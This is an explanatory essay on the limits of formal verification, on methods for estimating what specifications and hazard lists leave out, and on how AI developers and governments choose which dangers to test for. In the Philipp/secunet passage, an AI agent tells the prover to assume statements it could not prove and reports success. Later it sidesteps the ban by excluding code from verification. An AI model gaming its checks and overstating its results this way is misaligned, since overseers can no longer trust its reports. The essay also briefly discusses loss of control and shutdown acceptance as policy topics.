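Google DeepMind's AlphaProof Code project, announced in November 2026, covered one program and properties that people chose for it. Kohli and Chaudhuri (2026), in *Formal Verification of Signal’s Protocol with Gemini*, report that AI agents verified the core cryptographic protections of the messaging app Signal down to machine instructions. Schock (2026), in *AlphaProof Code*, writes that human experts decided what to prove and the agents produced the proofs in four weeks.

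Properties of this kind can rule out failures that the fuzz-test theorems allow. A messaging program could send everything unencrypted without ever crashing, but it would violate any property that requires messages to stay secret.

EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026) explains that the theorems cover only selected guarantees for a small test program that sets up one-to-one sessions and exchanges messages. They do not cover all of Signal's library, so they would not rule out a fault that appears only in group chats.

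The result also depends on about 26,000 lines of specifications and machine semantics, the formal description of what each processor instruction does. No proof shows that these lines are correct. seL4's proof is far longer, at about 6.5 million lines according to EconoTimes, but the specifications and semantics are still three times the length of the kernel's C code. A reviewer would have to read them closely to notice a missing requirement.

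DeepMind tested whether its properties were strong enough to catch real mistakes. According to Schock, the team put two previously fixed bugs back into a copy of the code, and each time the system proved that the altered version was insecure. This shows that the properties rule out those two bugs, but it is weaker evidence that they rule out kinds of bugs that nobody has yet found in Signal.

### An encoder that passed every proof

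In *The Prover Is the Judge*, Philipp (2026) describes a large collection of security software that AI agents wrote and verified under his supervision at the German company secunet. The tool GNATprove proved 49,280 statements about the code. The collection included FrodoKEM, which is a method for agreeing on secret keys and is meant to resist attacks by quantum computers.

FrodoKEM comes in several sizes, and one step packs a message into a grid of numbers. The agent's code always packed two bits into each number, which is right for the smallest size, but the larger sizes need three or four. GNATprove proved every property it was given for this code, and the code passed the standard tests for the smallest size. Only the tests for the larger sizes, which have known correct answers, revealed the mistake.

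By Philipp's own account, GNATprove had proved only that FrodoKEM was free of run-time errors, such as numbers that overflow or reads outside an array. Nobody had stated what the encoder should output, so the property was missing, although Philipp presents this as a correct proof of a wrong specification. He did prove that some older components, including the widely used cipher AES, gave correct output, because their mathematics was simple enough to model. Which properties he checked therefore depended partly on how hard they were to state.

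His version of SSH, a protocol for secure remote login, failed in a similar way. The agent swapped two items in the formula that derives the encryption keys, yet every proof succeeded. When the program connected to OpenSSH, an independent implementation, the opening handshake succeeded because it does not use those keys, but the first encrypted message failed. If both ends had run the agent's code, they would have made the same swap and communicated without error.

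An agent can also introduce a false assumption. In another component, the agent could not prove some statements, so it told GNATprove to assume them and reported success. A human reviewer caught this, and the project's rules now forbid it, but the agent later achieved much the same effect by excluding parts of the code from verification.

Failures like these cause disputes about what customers can expect from "verified" software. Symbolic Software's *On the Promises of 'High-Assurance' Cryptography* (2026) lists defects in libraries from the company Cryspen. One library lacked a check, required by its standard, that stops the process if the shared secret is all zeros. Cryspen's *The strengths and limits of formal verification* replies that verification removes whole classes of bugs from large parts of the code and lets reviewers concentrate on the rest. The company also began revising its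 documentation to make these distinctions clearer. Symbolic Software writes cryptographic code itself, so neither side is neutral, but it is easy to confirm that a required check is missing.

### Bugs that the proofs prevented or exposed

In its reply, Cryspen makes a good argument for checking familiar properties. It says that most bugs in cryptographic libraries such as OpenSSL are memory errors, wrong results or leaks through side channels such as timing. Engineers can state the absence of memory errors precisely, and proving it removes a large share of the known danger even if the list of properties is incomplete.

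Trying to write a proof also exposes bugs, and Anthropic and Theorem's project found hundreds this way. Lim and colleagues note that some of these bugs appear only with inputs of tens of megabytes, which random testing is unlikely to reach. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) mentions a buffer overflow in libexpat, a library that reads XML files. It also reports that Claude proved that the Linux kernel's zlib code follows the published standard, a much stronger property than the absence of crashes.

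Engineers can find a bug before they write any code. Category Labs' *finding bugs that frontier models miss* describes a rule meant to ensure that users of the Monad blockchain can always pay their transaction fees. The team started to model the rule in Rocq when it was only a written proposal, and found a flaw in the design within a few weeks. The team had to choose the right property before the proof attempt could test the design.

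Attempting a proof sometimes exposes errors in its assumptions as well as in the program. *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (2026) reports that AI agents verified xv6, a small operating system written for teaching. The work uncovered 11 bugs in its 6,657 lines, some of which could crash the system, and an error in the proof's model of the RISC-V processor.

*Keel* (2026) compared a verified program, Keel, with an unverified one that does the same job. Both check proofs that small programs are safe to add to the Linux kernel. The researchers fed both about 64 million deliberately damaged proofs. Keel never crashed, hung or leaked memory, while the same test exposed at least five bugs in the unverified checker. The researchers tested Keel despite its proof to check what the proof assumes works correctly, including the compiler and the real computer's memory.

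## How can anyone detect or estimate what was left out?

Fonseca and colleagues exposed a gap in IronFleet's specification by disabling part of the program and showing that it still passed verification. Engineers can apply the same test systematically to any verified system to find some of the missing properties. When they have no model to alter, they can estimate how much is still missing from the overlap between two teams' hazard lists, or from how often new kinds of incident occur. They can also ask other people to look for flaws in their reasoning.

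### Altering the system or the specification

Suppose an engineer alters the junction controller so that both lights stay red forever. If the only property is that the lights are never green together, the verifier still reports success. Nobody would accept the altered junction, so a property must be missing. Once the engineer adds the property "each light turns green again and again", the altered controller fails verification.

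*Coverage Metrics for Formal Verification*, by Chockler, Kupferman and Vardi, explains how to measure a specification's coverage with mutants, which are altered versions of the model. A program takes each state of the model in turn, flips one output there (for example, from red to green) and verifies the resulting mutant. If a property now fails, the specification covers that output in that state. If every property still holds, the mutant survives, which means the system could have produced the opposite output in that state and still passed.

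Deleting part of a design calls for a different test. If an engineer removes the controller's night mode, the junction can do fewer things, and any property that held for all its earlier behavior still holds for what remains. Every such mutant survives, however good the specification is. Chockler and colleagues therefore check whether any property has become vacuous, meaning that it now holds for a trivial reason. "At night, no road waits more than a minute" is trivially true without a night mode, so this property covered night mode. If no property becomes vacuous, the specification does not cover night mode.

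A property that holds vacuously in the original system is also a warning. Chockler and colleagues give the example of "every request is eventually granted" in a design where nothing ever makes a request. To detect this, a program replaces "is eventually granted" with something that is always false, which turns the property into "no request ever occurs". If that also holds, the original property passed without testing any grant. *Oracles That Cannot Fail* (2026) notes that vacuity checks alter the specification, whereas coverage checks alter the system.

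Tomb and Joshi (2025), in *Static Coverage in Deductive Software Verification*, show how badly a vacuous proof can mislead. Their example is a search function specified to return a position strictly between two others. A program calls it with positions 0 and 1. No whole number lies between them, so the specification is contradictory for this call, and anything follows from a contradiction. The verification tool Dafny therefore proves that a search for 47 in the list 42, 43 has found the number 45.

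Tomb and Joshi at Amazon built a check that records which facts each proof used and warns about the unused ones. It produced 707 warnings on four collections of verified code. About three quarters concerned redundant assumptions or assertions, which clutter a program but are harmless. The most serious mistake it found was a contradiction in the background rules that Dafny generates, which Dafny's developers have since fixed. Users do not always care about such warnings. Ben-David, Copty and colleagues note in *Vacuity in practice* that engineers regard only some of the vacuous properties in real projects as a problem.

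### What these checks have found

Several research groups have tried mutation on real specifications. Amaral, Mendes and Campos (2025), in *MutDafny*, made small changes to 794 verified programs, such as deleting a statement or replacing a plus with a minus. They inspected 284 of the mutants that still passed verification by hand, because some changes don't affect what a program does, and found five weak specifications, about one for every 241 lines of code. One of their examples is a program that lists the elements two arrays share. Its specification requires every element in the result to be in both arrays but doesn't require the result to include every shared element, so a mutant that always returns an empty list passes.

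In *IronSpec*, Goldweber, Yu and colleagues made specifications slightly stricter and checked whether the existing proof still passed. If it passes, the program already does something that its specification doesn't require, and the engineer has to decide whether it should be required. They combined this with automatic checks for unconstrained outputs and small proofs about particular cases, and found ten mistakes in the specifications of six verified systems. One system was a file system whose specification would accept a program that always returns an error. Another was an Amazon encryption library whose specification would accept a program that encrypts every message as a single zero byte. Across all their tests, 61 of the stricter specifications still passed, and they judged 13 of these to be false alarms.

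Weak specifications are common in the benchmarks researchers use to test AI models. Silva, Amaral and colleagues (2026), in *DafnyCert*, call a specification strong if it allows exactly one output for each permitted input, and weak if it allows more than one for some input. To prove that a specification is weak, they supply a second program that passes the same verification and an input for which the two programs give different outputs. Of 3,910 verified methods (small units of a program), 3,323 (85%) had weak specifications. One method calculates how many rungs to add to a ladder, but its specification requires only that the answer is not negative. For a ladder whose only rung is 463 units up, with steps of at most one unit, the original program answers 462, but a program that always answers 0 also passes verification.

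The benchmark's label for the ladder specification was "strong". Silva and colleagues proved that, among the benchmark's single-method files, 70% of the specifications labelled strong were weak. People labelled a smaller collection by hand, and 19 of their 20 wrong labels were also "strong" for a weak specification. Reading a specification is evidently a poor way to judge how much it rules out, at least for short programs like these.

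A strong specification can still be wrong. If someone had specified that the FrodoKEM encoder must pack two bits into every number, the specification would have been right only for the smallest size. It would have allowed only one output for each input, so Silva and colleagues' method would have certified it as strong. A mutant that packed three bits would have failed, although three bits was right for one of the other sizes.

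Mutation also cannot introduce anything that the model cannot represent. If the model of the junction records only colours, every mutant is another pattern of colours, and none includes a slow walker. Adding the timer to the model helps a little, because a mutant with a one-second red light survives, and an engineer who notices it may ask why the red lasts ten seconds and think of pedestrians. But the engineer may simply add the property "every red lasts at least ten seconds". The mutant then fails and the coverage figure improves, although ten seconds is still too short for a slow walker to cross.

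Mistakes can also hide one another. Goldweber and colleagues tested QBFT, a protocol that lets computers on a blockchain agree even if some of them are malicious. Its attacker model had one restriction too many and its specification was too permissive in two places, yet the overall proof passed. The researchers dismissed the surviving mutants of the attacker model as false alarms, because it is safe for an attacker to do less, but the mutants led them to wonder whether the model already allowed too little. They then used their own idea of an attacker to list particular things it ought to be able to do, and found that the model forbade one of them, copying a signature from one message into another.

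### Estimating from two lists

When two teams have searched for hazards separately, the overlap between their lists gives some indication of how much both have missed. Suppose team A finds 40 hazards and team B finds 35, with 28 in common. Team B has found 28 of A's 40, or 70%. If B is just as likely to find a hazard that A missed as one that A found, then B's 35 hazards are about 70% of the total:

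total ≈ 40 × 35 / 28 = 50

Between them, the teams have found 40 + 35 − 28 = 47, so about three remain.

Biologists call this method capture and recapture. They catch some animals, mark and release them, then see what share of a second catch is marked. According to *Estimating Omissions from Searches*, from the UK Atomic Energy Authority, Petersen devised it in 1896 to estimate the number of fish migrating into the Limfjord, and Lincoln did so independently in 1930 for waterfowl. Team A's list corresponds to the marked fish and team B's to the second catch.

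If there are ten more hazards that neither team can detect, the true total is 60, but the estimate stays at 50 because none of the three numbers in the formula changes. A biologist's estimate of a fish population would likewise leave out fish that swim below both nets.

Hazards that are merely hard to find also distort the estimate. Suppose there are 100 hazards, and each team has an 80% chance of finding each of 50 easy ones and a 20% chance of finding each of 50 hard ones. On average, each team lists 40 easy hazards and 10 hard ones. They share 32 of the easy ones but only 2 of the hard ones, so the estimate is

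50 × 50 / 34 ≈ 74

The teams have found 66 hazards between them. They would conclude that about 8 remain, when the real number is 34. The overlap consists mostly of easy hazards, which makes both teams look more thorough than they are.

The estimate can also be too high. This happens if one team concentrates on the electrics and the other on the brakes, because their lists then overlap very little. It also happens if the person comparing the lists does not realise that two entries describe the same hazard.

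### How well the overlap method has worked

Software engineers began using capture-recapture in 1992 to estimate how many faults remained after several people inspected a document. *Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research* (2004) found that most of the research evaluated the method and that engineers reported little experience of using it.

Evaluations show that capture-recapture tends to underestimate the number of defects. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models for Estimating Software Defect Content* (Briand, El-Emam and colleagues, 2001) used eight requirements documents with 15 to 29 known defects each. Six to eight software professionals at NASA had inspected each document separately. The researchers formed every possible team of two to six inspectors, estimated the number of defects from the overlap in what each team's members found, and compared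 the estimates with the true number. They tried several formulas, including some that allow for hard-to-find defects and weak inspectors.

None of the formulas worked satisfactorily with fewer than four inspectors. With three, the formula that Briand and colleagues recommend typically underestimated the total number of defects by 27%. Some alternatives came closer on average but occasionally gave totals that were far too high. Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam, in *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections*, also report underestimates, which they attribute to assumptions that software inspections do not fully meet. Briand and colleagues mention a study in which inspectors guessed what share of the defects they had found, with a median error of zero. An experienced team's judgment may therefore be as useful as the formula, although it is harder for anyone else to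 check.

Even these tests favored the method, because they counted only known defects, which people had made or discovered while developing the documents and the experimenters had then put back. The count left out defects that nobody had ever noticed, which are the kind the method is least able to detect.

Caseley and colleagues tried the formula on hazard analysis, using the lists of the two companies competing for the British defence contract. Halfway through, the companies had found 56 hazards between them and the formula gave an estimated total of about 67, suggesting that both had missed about eleven. By the end, they had found 46 and the estimated total was 46.9, suggesting that both had missed about one.

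The final figure is encouraging but probably optimistic. Both companies used HAZOP, checklists and experience of similar projects, so they were likely to miss the same hazards. The designs had also changed since the midpoint, and a different auditor compared the lists. A real test would be to count the hazards that emerged in service, though Caseley and colleagues point out that some may not emerge even over a system's whole working life.

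More practically, comparing the two lists let the ministry tell the winning company about some hazards it appeared to have missed, without using a formula. Most projects have only one team, so there is no overlap to measure, and almost none have the four that Briand and colleagues' results suggest are needed.

### Kinds of incident seen only once

Once a system is in use, engineers can make an estimate from its incident records. Suppose a city's junctions have had 200 incidents, which engineers have sorted into kinds, and 14 of those kinds have occurred exactly once. The Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next incident will be of a new kind is

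14 / 200 = 7%

The statistician I. J. Good published this formula in 1953 and credited the idea to Alan Turing, his wartime codebreaking colleague.

Of the 200 incidents, 14 were the only one of their kind. If the engineers had set aside one incident at random and looked at it last, they would have had a 14 in 200 chance of finding a new kind. The estimate works because the next incident is in nearly the same position.

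The algebra is short. Let p be the chance that any given incident is of a particular kind, and let N be the number of incidents. That kind is new at the last incident if it occurs then and at none of the N − 1 before, which has probability p(1 − p)^(N−1). The chance that the last incident is new is the sum of this over all kinds:

Σ p(1 − p)^(N−1)

A kind that occurs exactly once can do so at any of N positions, so the expected number of kinds seen once is N times the same sum. Dividing that number by N gives the chance of a new kind, without anyone having to know how many kinds exist or how likely each one is.

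If the estimated chance that an incident is of a new kind is 7%, the next ten incidents have about a 52% chance of including at least one new kind (1 − 0.93^10). The estimate is rough because it is based on only 200 incidents, and the true rate could easily be 3.5% or 10.5%. It is still useful to a city deciding whether its list of hazards is nearly complete.

The formula requires the incidents to be like independent draws from a pool that stays the same, so it stops working when the system or its use changes. The Therac-20's record was no guide to the Therac-25, which lacked some of the earlier machine's hardware interlocks. The pool also changes when a city lengthens its green lights or gets many more electric scooters.

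The estimate also depends on how engineers sort the incidents. If they put all 14 of the unusual ones into a category called "other", no kind of incident appears only once and the estimate falls to zero, although the junctions are as dangerous as before. The estimate also leaves out incidents that nobody reports, such as when a slow walker gives up and goes home.

The estimate also doesn't show how many kinds remain or how harmful they are. The 7% could come from one fairly common kind or from thousands of rare ones. A disaster that accounts for one incident in 100,000 hardly affects the figure, so the estimate can be close to zero even if the worst accident hasn't happened yet.

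### Organised challenge

Chockler and colleagues observe that the designer often writes the specification, so a behaviour missing from it has probably escaped the designer's attention too. This is a good reason to involve someone else. A safety case gives that person specific claims to challenge, because its writers divide a main claim into smaller ones and support each with evidence.

The junction's safety case might claim that pedestrians are safe because the light stays red for at least ten seconds while they cross, and support this with the proof about the timer. A defeater is a specific reason to doubt one of the steps, such as "some people need more than ten seconds to cross 12 metres". This one challenges the step from ten seconds to safety, not the proof. Once it is in the safety case, the engineers have to respond. They can time some pedestrians, lengthen the red light, or state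 openly that they accept the risk.

Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby made defeaters central to the method they set out in *Assurance 2.0* (2020). They want engineers to search for defeaters systematically and to document them and the answers to them, as engineers already do for hazards. One of their concerns is confirmation bias, the tendency to interpret evidence in favour of what one already believes. People who write a safety case are especially prone to it because their task is to argue that the system is safe.

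Bloomfield and Rushby's remedies include the countercase, a safety case for the opposite conclusion. Here, its writer would have to argue, with evidence, that the junction is unsafe. A reviewer of the original case may read "the red light lasts at least ten seconds", see that it is true and move on. The writer of a countercase must describe who gets hurt and how, and a person who takes too long to cross is an obvious example.

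Engineers still have little guidance on where to look for defeaters. Gohar and Hunter (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases*, say the search is unstructured, and they sort known defeaters into seven broad categories that others can reuse. *Defeater Cards* (2026) proposes a standard form for recording each defeater. The form lists the doubt, the claim it affects, whether a person or an automated tool raised it, the reviewer's expertise, and the risk that remains after the engineers respond. The entry on expertise may be the most useful for finding omissions, because it shows when, for example, every reviewer was a software engineer and none knew about pedestrians.

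### Does challenge find omissions?

Some of the best evidence that a second review can find omissions comes from verified software. Goldweber and colleagues were outsiders to the six systems they examined and say they were not experts in QBFT, yet the systems' developers confirmed all ten of the mistakes they found. Fonseca and colleagues were also outsiders. MacGregor's second analysis of an oil-refining unit likewise found causes that the first team had not listed, although it missed some that the first team had.

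This evidence supports a second review by people with a different starting point, but it doesn't show that writing down defeaters works better than an ordinary review of the same length. To test this, researchers would have to give similar teams the same safety case with known omissions, ask only some teams to write defeaters or a countercase, and count the omissions each team found. Briand and colleagues' documents with known defects would be a reasonable model for the experiment.

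A team can also do a limited second check within its own study. Turner recommends reviewing each boundary between sections of a plant twice, once from either side, to catch accidents that cross from one section to the next. While studying the first section, the team asks how faults in each section could affect the other, and it asks again when it reaches the second. This helps with gaps between sections, but the same people ask the questions each time.

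Outsiders can check more of what was left out if they know what the engineers decided to exclude. The developers of seL4 stated that their proofs did not cover timing, and David Cock and colleagues then measured how much information leaked through it. Hazard teams don't usually write down the hazards they judge not credible, so outsiders rarely get the chance to check them. If the teams listed each exclusion with the reason and the name of whoever decided, a reviewer with different knowledge could disagree. Investigators could also count the exclusions that turned out to be right, which would help answer the objection from hindsight.

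A list of assumptions can contain only what somebody considered. The junction's list might include "We assumed that everyone walks at 1.2 metres per second", and a reviewer who works with elderly people would object at once. But if the engineers never thought about pedestrians, the list will contain nothing about them, and the reviewer will have to notice the gap without help.

A challenge also has no effect unless someone with authority acts on it. Outsiders found the omission in the Therac-25 and asked AECL for an independent check of the turntable, but AECL did not act in time to prevent further overdoses.

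## Who decides what AI systems are checked for?

The companies that build the most capable AI models make most of the decisions about what those models are checked for. Nobody knows how to write a complete specification for a model that can discuss almost any subject and carry out work on a computer, so developers test for particular dangers instead, such as whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon. They list these dangers in public safety frameworks, along with what they will do if a model proves dangerous. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, compares twelve such frameworks and traces the idea to a proposal METR made in 2023.

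The list of dangers has the same role in these tests as the chosen properties have in a proof, though the tests are not proofs. A team looks for the dangers on the list and may delay a release because of them, but a model can pass every test and still be dangerous in a way the list doesn't include.

### Three developers' lists

The table compares OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July, and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), published in April. The entries for dangers that OpenAI was still researching come from *Indicator Risk Identification* (2025), a comparison by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stricter control of AI.

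| Danger | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological weapons | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Nuclear and radiological weapons | Under research | No | Yes |
| Cyberattacks | Yes | No | Yes |
| Large-scale manipulation of people | No | No | Yes |
| AI that acts against its developer's wishes | Under research | Yes | Yes |
| AI that greatly speeds up AI research | Yes | Yes | Yes |

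The table covers only the list that each company wrote on its own initiative, so a "no" does not mean that the company ignores the danger. OpenAI and Anthropic each have a second list, written to satisfy regulators. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, adds manipulation, loss of control, and nuclear and radiological weapons. Anthropic covers cyberattacks and nuclear weapons in a separate compliance framework.

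The companies also differ on how severe a harm must be to count. The Future of Life Institute reports that OpenAI's 2025 framework defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI's governance framework includes risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from one incident, so a danger that could kill 500 people meets only the lower threshold. Anthropic gives no number and describes catastrophic risks as the most severe potential harms, such as threats to human existence.

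Even when a danger is on the list, someone has to set the threshold at which a model is dangerous enough to need stronger safeguards. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a blog post about the 2025 version, raises moderate concerns about OpenAI's thresholds, especially for cyberattacks.

 

Anthropic has had to redefine one threshold repeatedly. Its policy calls for stronger protection if AI research becomes so automated that progress doubles, with one year bringing as much as two would have before. In April 2026, Anthropic (2026) clarified that it meant the pace of AI progress, not the productivity of researchers. In July it ruled on a harder case, in which AI tools double the pace of progress while a shortage of chips halves it. Anthropic would not count the threshold as crossed, because overall progress stays the same and it sees a strong argument that such a trend would continue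 instead of accelerating. That may be right, but the company excluded the case by revising a definition, and the headings don't show the change.

Microsoft has drafted an AI code of conduct that ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task, according to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (September 2026). The draft requires a model to accept shutdown, and to fail a task if it can only complete it by working around the rules.

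These rules are closer to the properties in a formal proof, because an engineer can examine a run and judge whether the model broke one. Like memory safety, they cover causes nobody has foreseen, since a model that resists shutdown breaks the rule whatever the cause. They do not cover harm that a model does while obeying its user. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training and plans to use a revised version to guide development from 2027.

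### How persuasion left OpenAI's list

OpenAI's first framework, from December 2023, tracked four dangers: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion and AI autonomy. The company rated each model from low to critical on all four, and could release it only if every rating was medium or lower once safeguards were in place. In 2024 it rated GPT-4o low on three of the dangers and medium on persuasion, the highest rating that still allowed release.

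In April 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from the tracked categories. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* describes the new version as "a sharper focus on the specific risks that matter most". According to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, a danger now had to be plausible, measurable, severe, novel, and either immediate or irreversible to qualify. OpenAI said it would deal with persuasion instead through its rules for how models behave, its restrictions on political campaigning and its investigations of influence operations.

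There is a reasonable argument for this. An influence operation needs accounts, an audience and many coordinated posts. A test before release can measure how persuasive a model's writing is, but it can't show whether anyone will build the rest of the operation. OpenAI later argued similarly in its governance framework that monitoring after release may suit these risks better than testing beforehand.

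But monitoring begins only once people can use the model, and OpenAI cannot monitor someone who runs one of its downloadable models on a private computer. Requiring that a danger be measurable keeps the list practical, but it also excludes any danger that nobody yet knows how to measure, however serious. Philipp's choice of properties for his security software had the same weakness, since he proved correct output mainly where the mathematics was easy to state.

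Oren Etzioni, a computer scientist who founded an organisation to detect political deepfakes, told Fortune at the time that the decision looked like a mistake because language models were becoming more persuasive. Courtney Radsch, who studies technology policy, said it ignored people who may be especially vulnerable, such as children and those living under authoritarian governments. But another safety researcher told the magazine that it seemed reasonable to handle the problem through OpenAI's terms of service.

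Other developers reached different conclusions. The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic recognised the danger of highly persuasive models but, after consulting experts, judged it "not yet sufficiently understood" to include. Google DeepMind had added harmful manipulation to its list by September 2025, five months after OpenAI removed persuasion from its own. All three companies could read the same published research, so the research alone did not determine what they included.

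OpenAI has since put persuasion back on one of its lists, because European rules require it. In its governance framework, OpenAI names harmful manipulation as one of four systemic risks. It sets out three levels of capability for cyberattacks, for weapons and for loss of control, but none for manipulation, and calls its approach "exploratory".

### Who can change the lists?

At OpenAI, seven people or groups may propose changes to the governance framework, including the head of preparedness, the general counsel and an internal safety advisory group. The legal department oversees the process and determines which updates the framework needs. OpenAI presents important changes to a committee of its foundation's board and to the board of its Irish subsidiary, then publishes them with reasons within 30 days. It may consult outside experts but does not commit to doing so.

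At Anthropic, the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy propose changes. The board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that appoints some of the company's directors. Between September 2023 and July 2026 Anthropic issued nine versions of the policy, five of them in 2026.

Frequent revision lets a company respond to new evidence but makes its policy a weaker promise. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic originally committed to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place in time. In February 2026 Anthropic replaced this commitment, arguing that if a careful developer stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace. The blogger thezvi objected in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the change broke promises people had relied on when making important decisions.

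Anthropic gives outsiders some opportunity to object. Every three to six months it publishes a risk report, which must include its criteria for choosing which dangers to assess. Outside reviewers can publish their disagreements with a report, and the trust can request an outside review. Anthropic must arrange one only if the report covers models that have crossed its threshold for automated AI research and the public version omits important information. Employees can report breaches of the policy, but the omission of a danger from the policy is not a breach. An employee who notices an omission can mention it when the company asks for comments on a draft report, and the chief executive and the responsible officer then decide whether the assessment is adequate.

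Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) contains something very like a coverage claim. Its argument about AI that acts against its developer's wishes consists of eight claims, and the seventh is "Threat modeling is sufficient". Stating this openly is useful because reviewers can then challenge it. The report spends about two pages on this claim and about twelve on the claim that unknown, severe and pervasive misalignment is very unlikely. Length is a poor measure of quality, but formal verification has a similar imbalance, with far more work going into the proof than into choosing what to prove.

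Google DeepMind chooses which dangers to check for based on internal expertise, outside studies and what it calls early research. The analysis *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* criticises the framework's thin section on governance and its reliance on internal judgment. *Google выводит команду по оценке рисков ИИ из DeepMind* (Darth Sahara, 2026) reported in August that Google had decided to move 90 specialists who assess the risks of its Gemini models to the department that handles public policy and government relations. The move separates them from the people who build the models, which could make them more independent, but their new department's work includes defending Google's interests to governments.

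### What governments require

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, gives developers a voluntary way to show that they comply with the AI Act. Independent experts drafted it with comments from about a thousand participants. Developers who sign must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation.

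Developers must also look for other risks. According to the Future of Life Institute's summary, a developer compiles a list of possible risks, taking into account what the model can do, how it tends to behave, and what tools and access it has. The developer then writes scenarios for each risk. Its testing should include open-ended exploration to reveal unexpected behaviour. Of all these rules, this one comes closest to requiring a hazard analysis.

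The developer still decides which risks the search has found. OpenAI's governance framework lists only the four risks that the Code names. The Code's list may have been complete, or OpenAI may have stopped once it had met the minimum. An outsider cannot tell which, because OpenAI does not publish the risks it considered and rejected.

California's SB 53, also from 2025, defines catastrophic risk more narrowly, as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also happen in one of a few ways, which Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) summarises as attacks with weapons of mass destruction, autonomous crime such as cyberattacks, and loss of control. The law excludes harm from information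 that was already public in much the same form, losses in share value, and lawful activity by the federal government.

This definition could cover a single incident with 51 deaths, but it would exclude a model that contributed to one death in each of 60 separate incidents. It would also exclude a manipulation campaign that changed an election result without killing anyone. Lawmakers had reasons to keep the definition narrow, since a vague one would leave companies unsure what to report. But the single-incident requirement resembles OSHA's list of single chemicals, which left out the danger of mixing them.

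SB 53 requires large developers to publish their frameworks and the results of their risk assessments, and to report serious incidents. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which campaigns for AI regulation, argues that this transparency is not enough. Publication lets outsiders notice what a framework omits, but it does not oblige the company to add anything.

The US federal government has relied on voluntary commitments. Six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump in September 2026. Reuters reported in December that they had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by January 31, 2027, so the companies may hire auditors a month before the standards exist. How much the audits can reveal will depend on those standards,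 because an auditor who checks only whether a company follows its own framework will not report a danger that the framework leaves out.

### Lists that copy one another

Governments and developers did not write their lists independently, so the heavy overlap between the lists is weaker evidence that they are nearly complete than it might seem. GovAI writes that company frameworks served as a foundation for SB 53, the EU's AI Act and a New York law. When Anthropic endorsed SB 53, it said the requirements would formalise practices it and many other developers already followed. Google DeepMind cites documents by OpenAI, Anthropic and METR in its framework.

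AI developers also propose new laws on what to test for. In June 2026, Anthropic (2026) published a plan that would require developers to test for four categories of catastrophic risk, including biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, and to answer to a government agency.

There are sensible reasons to borrow, since developers know their models best and a company that operates in many countries would struggle to follow several unrelated lists. But agreement between the lists is then weak evidence that they are complete, as it is for two hazard teams with the same training.

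### Evaluators, benchmark committees and the public

Developers often ask outside organisations to test their models. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026), for example, included independent external testing for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. Outside testers can find a dangerous ability that the company missed. But they usually work within a category the company has chosen, and if they notice a danger outside it, the company decides whether to add a category.

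Committees that write benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) can choose their own categories. *Introducing v0.5 of the AI Safety Benchmark from MLCommons* (Vidgen et al., 2024) lists 13 categories of hazard and provides tests for seven. MLCommons, a consortium of companies, universities and other organisations, later released AILuminate, a benchmark that covers 12 categories. They include child sexual exploitation, suicide and self-harm, hate, privacy and bad specialist advice, most of which are missing from the developers' lists of catastrophic risks.

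The lists differ mainly because the developers asked what could cause a catastrophe, while the committee asked what a chatbot should not say to its users. Neither list can replace the other, and a company may do well on one and badly on the other.

A few experiments have asked the public what rules AI systems should follow. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024) describes a project by Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation, in which about 1,000 Americans proposed rules for an AI chatbot and voted on one another's proposals. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast more than 38,000 votes. The researchers turned the statements with broad support into a constitution, which is a list of principles for training a model. They then trained one model on this constitution and another on Anthropic's own.

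About half of the ideas in the public's constitution matched Anthropic's. The public's version put more emphasis on impartial information and accessibility, and it included a principle that AI should adapt to people with disabilities. The model trained on it showed less social bias than the model trained on Anthropic's constitution and did about as well on tests of language and mathematics. Anthropic later added a disability rights principle from this experiment to the constitution for its Claude 3 models.

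The disability principle shows what wider participation can add. Like the slow walker at the junction, it concerns people designers can easily forget, and proposing it takes no technical knowledge. But the experiment was limited, because Anthropic and its partner designed the process and the participants all lived in one country. The participants were also choosing how a chatbot should behave rather than which catastrophes to test for.

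### A systematic search for AI hazards

Whoever chooses the list also needs a way to find what belongs on it. Mylius (2025), in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, criticises developers for having no systematic method. Their frameworks mention workshops, internal discussions and expert forecasts, but nothing like the procedures that chemical or aviation engineers follow. He argues that without such a method, nobody can be highly confident that a safety case has covered every significant risk. The Danish engineers had one and still missed hazards that they found only at start-up, so a method may be necessary but is not sufficient.

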